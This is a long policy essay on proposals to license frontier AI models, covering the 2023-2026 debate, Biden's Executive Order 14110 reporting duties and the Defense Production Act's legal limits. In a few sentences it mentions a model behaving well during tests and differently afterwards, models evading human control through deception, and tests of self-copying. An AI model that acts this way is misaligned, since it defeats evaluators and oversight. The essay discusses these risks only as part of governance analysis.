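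Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, suggested in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that people could bypass even the data centers by linking their gaming computers over the internet and training a model together. Stopping them would require surveillance of personal computers. He cited Folding@home and SETI@home as precedents, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins and search for signals from space. But neither project trained anything like a frontier model, and a group large enough to do so would find it hard to stay secret.

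More recent supporters of regulation reject the claim that it can't be enforced. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways outsiders can verify and audit. That claim is more plausible for a handful of large American companies than for foreign governments or criminals.

Developers could also escape the rules by moving abroad. Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, wherever the developer is based. A company that wanted American customers would then gain little by leaving. The history of drug regulation is somewhat encouraging. European countries long had weaker approval rules than the United States, and Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe moved toward the American standard. But patients mostly buy drugs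 through doctors and insurers, who insist on approved products, and nobody does this for models that people can download.

### How a license could protect the companies it was meant to control

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would make AI riskier by leaving only a few companies able to build the best models. If thousands of apps rely on one model, a single security flaw can expose all of them. A job applicant could be rejected everywhere because every employer uses the same screening tool. Those few companies would also decide what their chatbots may say, and could influence the opinions of many users.

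The objection that a license would leave the market to a few firms is hard to reconcile with the objection that it is unenforceable, because a rule that everyone can evade won't keep competitors out. Both can be true only if a license deters law-abiding competitors but fails to stop criminals. That is possible, but critics who make both objections would have to show it.

Regulatory capture is probably the best argument against requiring permission in advance, and it can happen without bribery or bad faith. It starts with fixed costs, because a developer has to pay for tests, audits, security and lawyers however many users it has. If this costs $20 million a year, a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI adds 2% to its costs, while a challenger that spends $40 million adds 50%. Carpenter and Ezell note that in drug regulation the main expense is the experiments before the agency's decision,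 so the size of the barrier depends mostly on how much testing the regulator demands.

Someone then has to write the tests. The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them, so an agency without its own experts has to rely on what those companies tell it. Without asking for anything improper, the companies can recommend the tests they already run and the security systems they have already bought. Compliance would then cost them little but cost a newcomer with a different approach a lot.

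The barrier then reinforces itself, because with fewer new firms entering, fewer people outside the established companies know enough to challenge the tests, and the agency relies on those companies even more. Kapoor and Narayanan expected licensed companies to dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. They regarded the lobbying for a license as regulatory capture already under way.

Anderljung and colleagues recognized this danger and proposed several remedies. The government could subsidize compliance for small developers, involve many interest groups in rulemaking, rotate staff between jobs, and make regulators wait before joining companies they had regulated. A compute threshold would also exempt most small firms, and any company that can afford an enormous training run can probably afford to comply.

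These measures would help with cost and conflicts of interest, but less with the question of who writes the tests. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI when he wrote in June 2026, thought that the leading developers' own safety frameworks were the best starting point for standards because nobody else was better placed to write them. He may well have been right, but whoever sets the standards would then depend on the developers, as people who make the capture argument predict.

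Howard feared more than unfair competition. A company that offers a chatbot gives the public limited, controlled use of its model, while its own staff have the full model and can retrain it or use it to build a better one. Howard argued that if AI becomes extremely powerful, the few people with full access could come to dominate everyone else, and others would steal, bribe or blackmail to join them. A licensing board that decided who could build such models might itself become the most powerful group in the world. He accepted that if AI turned out to be merely an important technology, licensing would be a shame but not a disaster.

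Some of this imbalance would exist without a license, because only rich organizations can afford to train frontier models. A license would do the most damage if it stopped a developer from giving its model away.

### Open-weight models and small firms

A license for a frontier model would probably come with conditions such as monitoring users, blocking dangerous requests and withdrawing the model if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model can't meet these conditions, because people who download the parameters keep their copies and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. Howard pointed out that an open-weight model could be trained in exactly the same way as an approved commercial one and still fail to offer the same guarantees. A licensing requirement could therefore ban open-weight frontier models without mentioning them.

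Howard thought that would make people less safe, because outside experts could no longer examine the most powerful models and prepare defenses. He cited researchers at Stanford and Princeton who had told the government that security flaws are easier to find and fix in open models.

Anderljung and colleagues agreed that open models can be a public good, since they make AI cheaper and help academics hold companies to account. But they thought it might be prudent to hold back the most dangerous abilities until developers could release them safely, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the company has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because a company can usually fix a software flaw in weeks or months, whereas nobody knows how long it would take to make a dangerous open-weight model safe, or whether it is possible.

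Rules might also cover less powerful open models, because someone could download a model that fell just below a compute threshold and train it past that point. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for releasing open models trained with ten or a hundred times less computation than the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, these requirements could start to apply at 10^25 or even 10^24. Outside estimates put GPT-4 within that range.

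The effect of licensing on small firms would depend on what they do. A start-up that wanted to train a frontier model would face the full cost of a license. A firm that built an app using a larger company's licensed model might benefit, because that company would already have dealt with the most serious risks. Other firms retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and a regulator might also want to approve those changes if they made the model more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell warn that such firms often lack the money, expertise and inside information about the original model that proper testing requires.

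### Regulating the use instead

Howard proposed regulating what people do with AI instead. He argued that a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, so it can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. Similarly, the law doesn't hold paper makers responsible for blackmail letters. He wanted strict rules for high-risk uses such as medicine, disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and better protection of that infrastructure. If a desktop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, he would rather secure the printers than restrict the world's computers.

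IBM had taken a similar position at the May 2023 hearing, and that position still has supporters. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to apply existing laws to AI within each industry by default.

This approach works well when the user is a hospital or a bank, because a regulator already knows where to find it. The approach works badly against a terrorist who has downloaded a model, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out. It may also miss a model that someone steals before release or that a company uses only internally. Howard's proposal to secure DNA printers would help in some of these cases, but only if people secured the printers in time.

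Other critics wanted the government to learn more before it chose how to regulate. Guha and colleagues warned against a rush to heavy regulation. A policy brief from the same Stanford project, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Stanford HAI, 2023), opposed a single powerful AI regulator because so many agencies already shared the job. It recommended reporting of harmful incidents, along with outside audits overseen by the government, so that officials could learn about risks and check companies' claims without hiring a huge staff.

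A government can use both licensing and liability. A drug company needs approval before it sells a drug, and patients can still sue it afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval, liability and professional standards operate side by side in many industries, so evidence that liability is useful does not show that a license is unnecessary.

### Testing the drug comparison

Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that AI should have something like the FDA, and many people have repeated the comparison. Carpenter, who has written a history of the agency, and Ezell examined what makes drug approval work. Its core is the regulator's power both to require tests and to stop a product if the results are not good enough. Companies have a reason to do the tests properly because the regulator can refuse approval, and the results give it a basis for refusing.

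That combination depends on conditions that are easy to take for granted with drugs.

| What approval depends on | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Known companies | Each drug has a sponsor responsible for the application | The main developers are known, but many other firms modify and deploy their models |
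| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, with statistics from large trials | Possible harms that have never happened and have no reliable odds |
| Testing that officials can see | Human trials need the agency's clearance and involve outside clinics | Developers share limited and inconsistent information about their tests |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers, doctors and drug enforcement agencies help expose unapproved products | Data centers can see huge training runs, but smaller or foreign ones may escape notice |

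Carpenter and Ezell consider measuring risk perhaps the most important problem. Researchers in a drug trial can count how many patients suffer liver damage. Regulators also know which early signs matter, so they often approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. AI has no well-established early sign of a catastrophe. Red-team tests can help, but testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. The stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also learn to behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

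Oversight is difficult even where the government has far more experience. Drug companies promised 85 follow-up studies for medicines approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later. In 2022, government agencies employed more than 60,000 people to examine banks, but had no comparable workforce to examine AI developers.

The drug comparison also gives some support to the capture argument. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with a few large companies, because officials can keep track of them and the companies can afford to comply. The industry structure that makes a license workable may therefore be the one that Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan most wanted to avoid.

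Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of an FDA for AI. The FDA's powers took decades to develop. Under a 1906 law, the government could inspect drugs and remove them once they were on sale, but it could not block most drugs in advance. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s, but did not require companies to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Better statistics and clinical trials made the stricter system possible, and public crises helped bring it about. AI regulation could follow a similar path, with regulators using required reports to learn what to test before they gain the power to refuse permission.

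That is a good argument for starting with reports, but it assumes there is time to learn. The early drug laws improved partly because disasters exposed their weaknesses, and those disasters were small enough for the country to recover from. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might not leave that chance, in which case stricter rules might have to come first.

*Certified Safe* (2024) argued for "earnest consideration" of an approval system for frontier AI, but recommended several steps that the government should seriously pursue first. It noted that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Unlike a general-purpose model, though, each of those devices has a defined medical purpose. By May 2026, licensing was under discussion again in Washington, and CSIS's *AI Licensing Comes Full Circle* (2026) argued that adapting existing rules would not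 be enough for a technology that keeps changing.

### Who had changed position by 2026

The biggest reversal came within the Trump administration. According to Ball, a draft executive order that leaked in late 2025 dismissed AI's catastrophic potential as a "purely speculative suspicion". In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary testing program for frontier models. The administration then temporarily forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model from the public, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Ball adds that most of the officials now making decisions had not worked on AI policy a year earlier, so the reversal was partly due to a change in personnel.

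Ball called the result a licensing system in all but name, as did the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ball mainly objected that nobody, including the officials making the decisions, knew what a company had to do to get permission. Developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, so every week of waiting was expensive. In October the government still had not published its framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, could not establish which models it covered.

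Libertarians saw the episode as confirming their old fear of political abuse. The Cato Institute (2026) warned that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies the government disliked, and that the danger was greater for a product people use to express themselves. Anderljung and colleagues had also listed political abuse among their doubts in 2023. Stratfor judged in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on releases and exports threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

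These objections are serious when restrictions are unpublished and improvised, but weaker against a licensing system created by Congress, with published standards, deadlines and a right to appeal. Such a system could still be slow or political, though a company would at least know what it had to prove.

Ball's views show how much the two camps had come to overlap. He agreed with the administration that something had to be done about catastrophic risks. A year earlier, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had proposed regulating large developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. Under Ball's 2026 plan, the government would approve private auditors, who would check whether developers followed their own safety plans and how they used AI to build better AI. He suggested incentives for developers to take part, such as protection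 from some lawsuits, and said that governments could also require the largest developers to hold a certificate "in order to participate in the AI field". That requirement would make the certificate a license for the company, although a private auditor would decide whether to refuse it.

Kapoor and Narayanan changed their position less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than with a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Bommasani expect abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also write that slowing change "can buy valuable time", a more favorable view of delay than in the 2023 essay. But they still expect highly capable models to be widely available, and they think the most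 neglected task is making society more resilient to misuse and accidents. They have become more sympathetic to the people worried about powerful AI, but they continue to prefer other defenses to restricting access.

### What the two sides really disagree about

The two sides' positions overlapped on some points. Almost nobody in 2023 argued for licensing every AI model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, Howard wanted to secure the equipment that makes DNA, and Ball called for both screening and better detection of outbreaks. All of them accepted that safety tests were immature and that regulators depended too much on industry expertise.

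Supporters of licensing and Ball disagree about whether a delay would help. Supporters think that if licensing held back a dangerous ability for two years, that time could be used to prepare defenses. Ball thinks the defenses depend on giving many people access to the best models, so a delay would weaken defenders too. Who is right may depend on the danger. Software companies can use a powerful model to find and fix their own security flaws, but a better model doesn't by itself give a city more vaccine or hospital beds.

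Anderljung and colleagues worried most about a criminal or hostile government with a powerful model, while Howard worried most about a few companies and officials keeping such models to themselves. Better tests can't settle this disagreement, because even a perfect test of a model wouldn't show how a licensing board would use its power.

Finally, they disagree about what to do while the evidence is poor. In 2023 Howard thought there was time to wait, and cited two forecasters who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That forecast looks far too confident now. By 2026 Ball, who shared Howard's worry about concentrated power, was writing that "we do not have much time". But however urgent the problem is, a regulator still needs a standard to apply. When Lorica considered a proposal to make developers evaluate their internal models before using them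 to build new ones, the questions were who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Supporters of a license had been trying to answer the same questions since 2023.

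## What the White House did instead and the reasons its officials gave

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded the leading AI companies to make public promises, and in October it ordered developers to report on some of the subjects those promises covered. Officials gave several reasons for not going further, and stressed different ones depending on when they spoke and to whom.

### The promises of July 2023

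Administration officials discussed the companies' responsibilities before Altman proposed a license to the Senate. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), a reporter asked whether officials trusted the companies to check their own products, given Silicon Valley's history with social media. A senior official answered that the government would do some things itself, but that the companies had "an important responsibility" and the White House wanted to discuss how the companies would meet it.

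On July 21, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks
- share information about risks with governments, researchers and one another
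- protect unreleased model weights, another name for a model's parameters, from hackers and from their own staff
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report security flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a piece of content
- publish reports on what their systems can do and where people should not use them
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks
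- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Some of the commitments asked little of the companies. Many AI companies already did red-team tests, according to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. The last commitment was to do something they were keen to do anyway. Although the White House put the testing commitment under a heading about making products safe before release, the companies promised only to test their models, not to hold back any that did badly.

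It was also hard to check whether the companies had kept their word. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no standards for judging them, and the White House could not say when they would report on their progress or when outsiders would review it. O'Brien and Miller's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, written for the Associated Press, noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would provide it.

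Officials presented the promises as a stopgap. When eight more companies signed up in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action" and mentioned the executive order then in preparation. Axios saw a risk that politicians would use the promises to justify moving slowly on tougher laws, though an official told reporters that the administration was still talking to Congress about the need for legislation.

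The companies visibly kept at least one promise. By mid-2024 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing long accounts of their safety tests when they released major models. But each company chose what to publish, and the government had no right to see the rest until Biden signed his order.

### Who had to report, and what

The reporting duty comes from section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). The section directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models", and from anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster.

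The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

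A developer may not know until after training whether its model can do these things. The order therefore used a threshold for training compute as a temporary substitute, which the Commerce Secretary could replace after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

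Henshall (2023) reported in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, an article for TIME, that no model had yet reached the 10^26 threshold. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, attended a White House briefing on the order and recalled an official explaining that the administration wanted to leave out existing models and cover most of the next generation. The choice of threshold is disputed, but it meant that when Biden signed the order, no developer had a finished general-purpose model to report.

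A developer above the threshold had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how it protected them from theft
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve the results or strengthen security

Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, joined by very fast connections, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations, though real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum. These reports would have helped officials find where someone could train a covered model, even if the developer did not report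 it. Under a separate part of the order, based on emergency powers, Commerce had to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

The companies reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency better known for running export controls. The new AI Safety Institute, also in Commerce, wrote guidance on testing. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that officials would base their questions to the companies on the institute's guidance.

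The testing provision was weaker than many descriptions of it. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote its guidelines for red-team tests, companies had to report the results of "any" tests they had conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had run no such tests would have had nothing to report. Altman had told the Senate in May that, before release, a model should have to pass a test of whether it could copy itself, but Biden's order required companies to report the result only if they had run such a test.

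In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule. Companies would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if they planned, within the next six months, to train a model above 10^26 operations or acquire a large enough computing cluster. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. Like the order, the proposed rule gave officials no power to refuse permission. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, removing the instruction it was based on.

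### After a failed test

Suppose a company had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and found that it could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The company would have had to report the training run, its security measures, this finding and its attempts to fix the problem, including those that failed. Section 4.2 would still have allowed it to release the model immediately afterward.

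Helen Toner, a director at CSET, the Georgetown research center, told Henshall that it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* made the same observation and noted that the order had no licensing regime of the kind Altman had supported. Toner thought the order was simply meant to get the government more information, because a few companies were telling it that they did not know what their systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous.

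At the signing ceremony, Biden described a much stronger requirement than his order contains. He said he was using the Defense Production Act to make companies "prove" their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. That would have been a license, because a company that could not supply the proof would have had to keep its model off the market. The order sets no standard of proof and names no official to decide whether a company has met one.

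Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave a description closer to the order's text. The day after the signing, she told CNBC that companies would have to describe their safety precautions and "allow us to judge whether that's enough". Her department would have had the information to do that. She added that it planned to hold the companies accountable, but the order did not explain how. If officials found the precautions inadequate, they could have telephoned the chief executive, warned other agencies or looked for another law to use. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected them to go further and block the model or even order its deletion under the Defense Production Act. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, thought that would be a stretch.

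Other parts of the order suggest that its drafters had not ruled out binding rules. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to report on which kinds of AI model might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and the report had to include recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use of these models". Those recommendations could have included a license to train or release a model. The order also told officials to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. These instructions are hard to reconcile with later claims that the administration wanted to avoid regulation altogether, although the president did not have to adopt the recommendations he requested.

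### What officials said in 2023

Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, gave the clearest early statement that the White House lacked power. On the eve of the July promises, he told Axios (*Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*) that the government needed legislation to hire enough experts and to have "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable". He also wanted a law to make the administration's actions last.

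His phrase could include a license, but it could equally mean a power to require safety tests or to fine companies that broke their promises. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, was vaguer, telling Axios that the government would have to do "a lot more" and that he thought the companies recognized this.

The White House had admitted that it had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Axios that this was "a bad place to be in". She promised "waves of action". The admission can support either side of the licensing debate, since it is a reason to doubt a regulator's decisions and also a reason to put the burden of proof on the company.

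Toner told Henshall that at a briefing before the October order came out, a senior official said Biden had asked his team to find every lever and pull them all. Toner concluded that the administration was reaching the limits of executive power and that Congress would have to do the rest.

### Buchanan's changing emphasis

In June 2024 Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the government could not make companies tell the public what data they had trained on, require more secure AI systems, or make companies put visible labels on AI-generated content. He said the administration was using its executive powers to the full, and "at some point we are going to need Congress." He recalled that Biden had invited the four leading senators on AI to the Oval Office the day after he signed the order.

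But when the host asked whether the government would set limits on frontier models, Buchanan said the order "doesn't limit what they can develop" and that he didn't think the administration wanted to be "unduly limiting the potential of AI". He did not say that the government lacked the power to set limits. He may also have believed that, but the powers he listed as missing were all powers to make companies disclose, secure or label something, and he did not mention the power to refuse permission.

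He also told the podcast that the order would make sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests" and that what they were developing was safe. The first claim is defensible, because a duty to report test results puts pressure on companies to run tests. The second is closer to what Biden said in his speech than to what section 4.2 required.

At a December event transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said the administration had tried to take "a light touch" on AI, even in the executive order. He called the AI Safety Institute "totally non-regulatory" and stressed that companies worked with it voluntarily. He said the government had "very little control over what companies put out" because AI was the first revolutionary technology in generations that the Defense Department had not funded. He did not regret this, and he praised private industry for doing work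 that taxpayers did not have to pay for.

Buchanan made these remarks a month after Trump won the election on a platform that included repealing the order, and he was arguing that the next administration should keep much of it. That gave him a strong reason to make the policy sound mild. His host, Gregory Allen, said of the 2022 limits on selling advanced chips to China that the justification an administration writes down to satisfy the law need not include all the reasons officials had in mind. What officials later say in public may also be incomplete.

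Buchanan defended the light-touch approach by citing the history of American railroads. Early trains crashed often, and people avoided them. Once the railroads had better brakes, signals and common standards, accidents fell and trains ran faster. He concluded that safety measures can speed up a technology. The example supports that conclusion, but it is weak support for voluntary rules, because Congress required air brakes and automatic couplers in 1893.

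### After leaving office

Buchanan spoke most freely in March 2025, on The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He said the duty to share safety test results was the closest the administration had come to regulating AI. The companies had promised to do the tests, and the administration then told them to share the results. Some chief executives had estimated that this took one day of an employee's work.

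He denied that the companies had asked for the duty. He said they had not known it was coming, and not all of them were pleased. In his experience, they seldom lobbied for particular policies, though they did want help with electricity supplies. Mostly they warned him to prepare for more powerful AI. His account deserves some weight because he was there, but he was also defending his own work against a charge of regulatory capture. The companies had known since July that some kind of order was coming, because the White House had announced it.

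Klein objected to Buchanan that officials were predicting perhaps the most transformative technology in history while asking companies for almost nothing. Buchanan replied that a government needs to understand what it is doing and why before it acts. He thought officials could consistently expect very powerful AI soon without having a detailed plan for 2027. He gave open-weight models as an example. The administration had no answer on them when Biden signed the order, so it asked the public for comments, and in July 2024 it reported that there was not yet enough evidence to justify restrictions.

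Klein also raised nuclear power, which its supporters believe regulators stifled after a few frightening accidents. Buchanan called the problem profound and said the administration had tried to build institutions that understood the technology. He said Trump's officials would have to decide whether the voluntary testing should become mandatory.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an adviser to Trump, describes what Biden's officials wanted very differently. In a recording that Klein played, he claimed that senior White House staff told him in May 2024 that two or three large companies would control AI under direct government regulation, and that start-ups would have no place in the industry. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and was not sure it was the same conversation. He pointed to the order's measures to promote competition, but said he could not speak for every colleague.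 If Andreessen remembered correctly, at least some officials wanted far more control in a second term than the light-touch approach Buchanan described.

In May 2026 Buchanan moved toward supporting binding rules himself. He and Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House, wrote an article for the New York Times, which the Foundation for American Innovation republished in part as *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026). They argued that AI had become powerful enough to pose immediate risks to national security. They wrote that AI systems could barely produce coherent paragraphs when Biden took office but now outscored human experts on many tests. According to the AI Law Wiki (2026), they also called for tighter export controls on advanced chips.

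Their main domestic proposal was that Congress require AI developers to have their safety claims and procedures audited by independent expert bodies overseen by the government. This would go well beyond a duty to report, because an outsider would check the company's account. It would become a license only if a developer that failed its audit had to stop.

The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* attacked the proposal as a way to protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, and noted the article's disclosure that Buchanan is an outside adviser to the company. His change of position may owe something to this new role, but it may equally reflect how much the models improved between 2023 and 2026.

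### No stated decision against a license

None of these statements describes a meeting at which officials considered and rejected a license, or a request to Congress for the power to grant one. Zients came closest to such a request when he called for "regulatory authority", and Buchanan came closest to opposing a license when he said he did not want to limit AI unduly, but neither mentioned licensing in those remarks.

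The lack of a public explanation is only weak evidence that officials never discussed licensing. Altman had proposed a license in a televised hearing, and officials were meeting his company regularly, so they must at least have heard the idea. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public cannot request records from Biden's White House until January 2030, and some confidential advice to him can stay closed until 2037.

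### Four explanations and what each predicts

The officials' remarks support the three explanations that people usually give for the missing license, and they suggest a fourth.

A lack of legal power would explain why the White House chose reporting, even if everyone there had wanted licensing. On this view, Biden went as far as the law allowed, and his order left a gap after a failed test because he lacked the authority to fill it. Zients's appeal to Congress and Buchanan's list of missing powers are both consistent with this explanation.

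The companies could have shaped the result without a secret deal, or even insincerity, simply by making reporting much easier than the other options. They had most of the expertise and met officials often. Their July promises gave the White House a list of things they had already agreed to do. Turning part of that list into a legal duty was quick and unlikely to provoke a lawsuit, whereas licensing would have meant a fight over details that the companies had never settled among themselves.

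Uncertainty about what to license was a more practical problem. A licensing officer needs to know which models to examine and what counts as a failure. In 2023 the government had neither a settled definition of a dangerous model nor a reliable test for one. Officials who understood this could have wanted licensing eventually and still thought it sensible to start by collecting test results. Prabhakar's admission and Buchanan's remark about understanding before acting suggest this reasoning.

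The fourth possibility is that officials preferred light rules. They may have believed that licensing would slow American companies, help China and shut out start-ups, and that reports and voluntary testing would make AI safe enough for now. If so, they would have made much the same choice even if a statute had allowed them to require licenses. Buchanan's comments in June and December 2024 are the best evidence for this explanation, though Zients's interview is the best evidence against it.

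| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing legal power | The binding parts of the order stay close to existing statutes, and officials ask Congress for more | Officials knew of a law that would have let them block a model and chose not to use it |
| Company preferences | The duties resemble what the companies had already offered and cost them little | Officials imposed costly duties that the companies opposed, or turned down a license that the companies were seriously pressing for |
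| Uncertainty about what to license | The thresholds are provisional, much of the work goes into tests, and support for binding rules grows as evidence builds up | Officials had a workable definition and a reliable test in 2023 and ignored them |
| Preference for light rules | Officials never seek a power to refuse and leave some available powers unused | Officials drafted a license or asked Congress for one |

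All four explanations predict a mild reporting duty, so the order's mildness is not evidence for one over another. Buchanan's 2026 article supporting mandatory audits fits the uncertainty explanation well, but a former official who had always wanted more power could have written the same article.

One explanation can also be mistaken for another. An administration that knows it lacks the legal power to require licenses has little reason to work out which models would need one, or to ask the companies what they would accept. Its files might then contain no definition of those models, no draft rule and no sign of enthusiasm, which a historian could wrongly attribute to uncertainty or a preference for light rules. The best place to start is therefore whether the statute Biden used could have allowed the government to refuse a license.

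## Could the Defense Production Act have supported a license?

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the military could get supplies ahead of civilian buyers. If the act would also have let officials block a model, a lack of legal power can't explain why the White House required only reports.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 paper by the research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation". But it ranked the DPA first among the existing laws that might support part of such a system.

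The original act had seven parts, called titles. In 1953 Congress let four expire, including the one that let the government requisition private property, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Of the three that remain, Title III lets the government offer companies loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to increase production. The government could attach safety conditions to that money, but a developer could avoid them by turning it down. Any power to license would have to come from Title VII or Title I.

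### Title VII and the power to ask questions

Biden's order cited the DPA without naming a provision, but its wording and later Commerce Department statements suggest that it relied on section 705, in Title VII. That section lets the president require reports and inspect records and premises when this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or administration of this Act". In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) notes that the section also covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

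This authority has mainly been used for studies in which the Bureau of Industry and Security surveys the companies in an industry and reports on the industry's weaknesses, as it did for information technology supply chains in 2022. The bureau last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Each survey covered a single point in time, whereas Biden's order required developers to keep reporting indefinitely, which LawAI considered unusual.

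Section 705 could not have supported a license, however generously a court interpreted it, because it lets officials demand information but not refuse permission.

Another part of Title VII, section 708, lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and protects the participants from antitrust suits. LawAI suggested that AI developers could use it to adopt shared safety standards or limit the growth of their training runs, which might amount to a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime". But any developer could decline to join. In June 2026 Trump made the formal finding required for such agreements on munitions, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026).

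### Title I and the power to direct business

Title I is much more coercive. It lets the government require a company to accept a contract it is able to perform and to fill the government's orders before other customers' orders. Regulations give these government orders one of two ratings. A "DO" order takes priority over ordinary business, and a "DX" order takes priority over DO orders and ordinary business. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used the priority power to get masks and ventilators on the government's timetable.

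Priority orders make companies produce things, so they would be poorly suited to keeping a model off the market. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent as he shall deem necessary or appropriate" for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government used this power in the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories.

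### From rationing copper to blocking a model

The case for using the allocation power on AI starts with the meaning of "national defense". In 1950 the term covered military and atomic energy work. Mehra writes that Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure after September 11, 2001. The committee that coordinates the use of Title I says in its guidance that Title I powers can help the country prepare for terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. Dangerous AI models could contribute to all three, so a president could argue that controlling them promotes national defense.

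LawAI described two ways to build a partial license out of Title I:

- The Commerce Department could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements.
- It could order companies that did not meet them to put other work ahead of developing potentially dangerous models.

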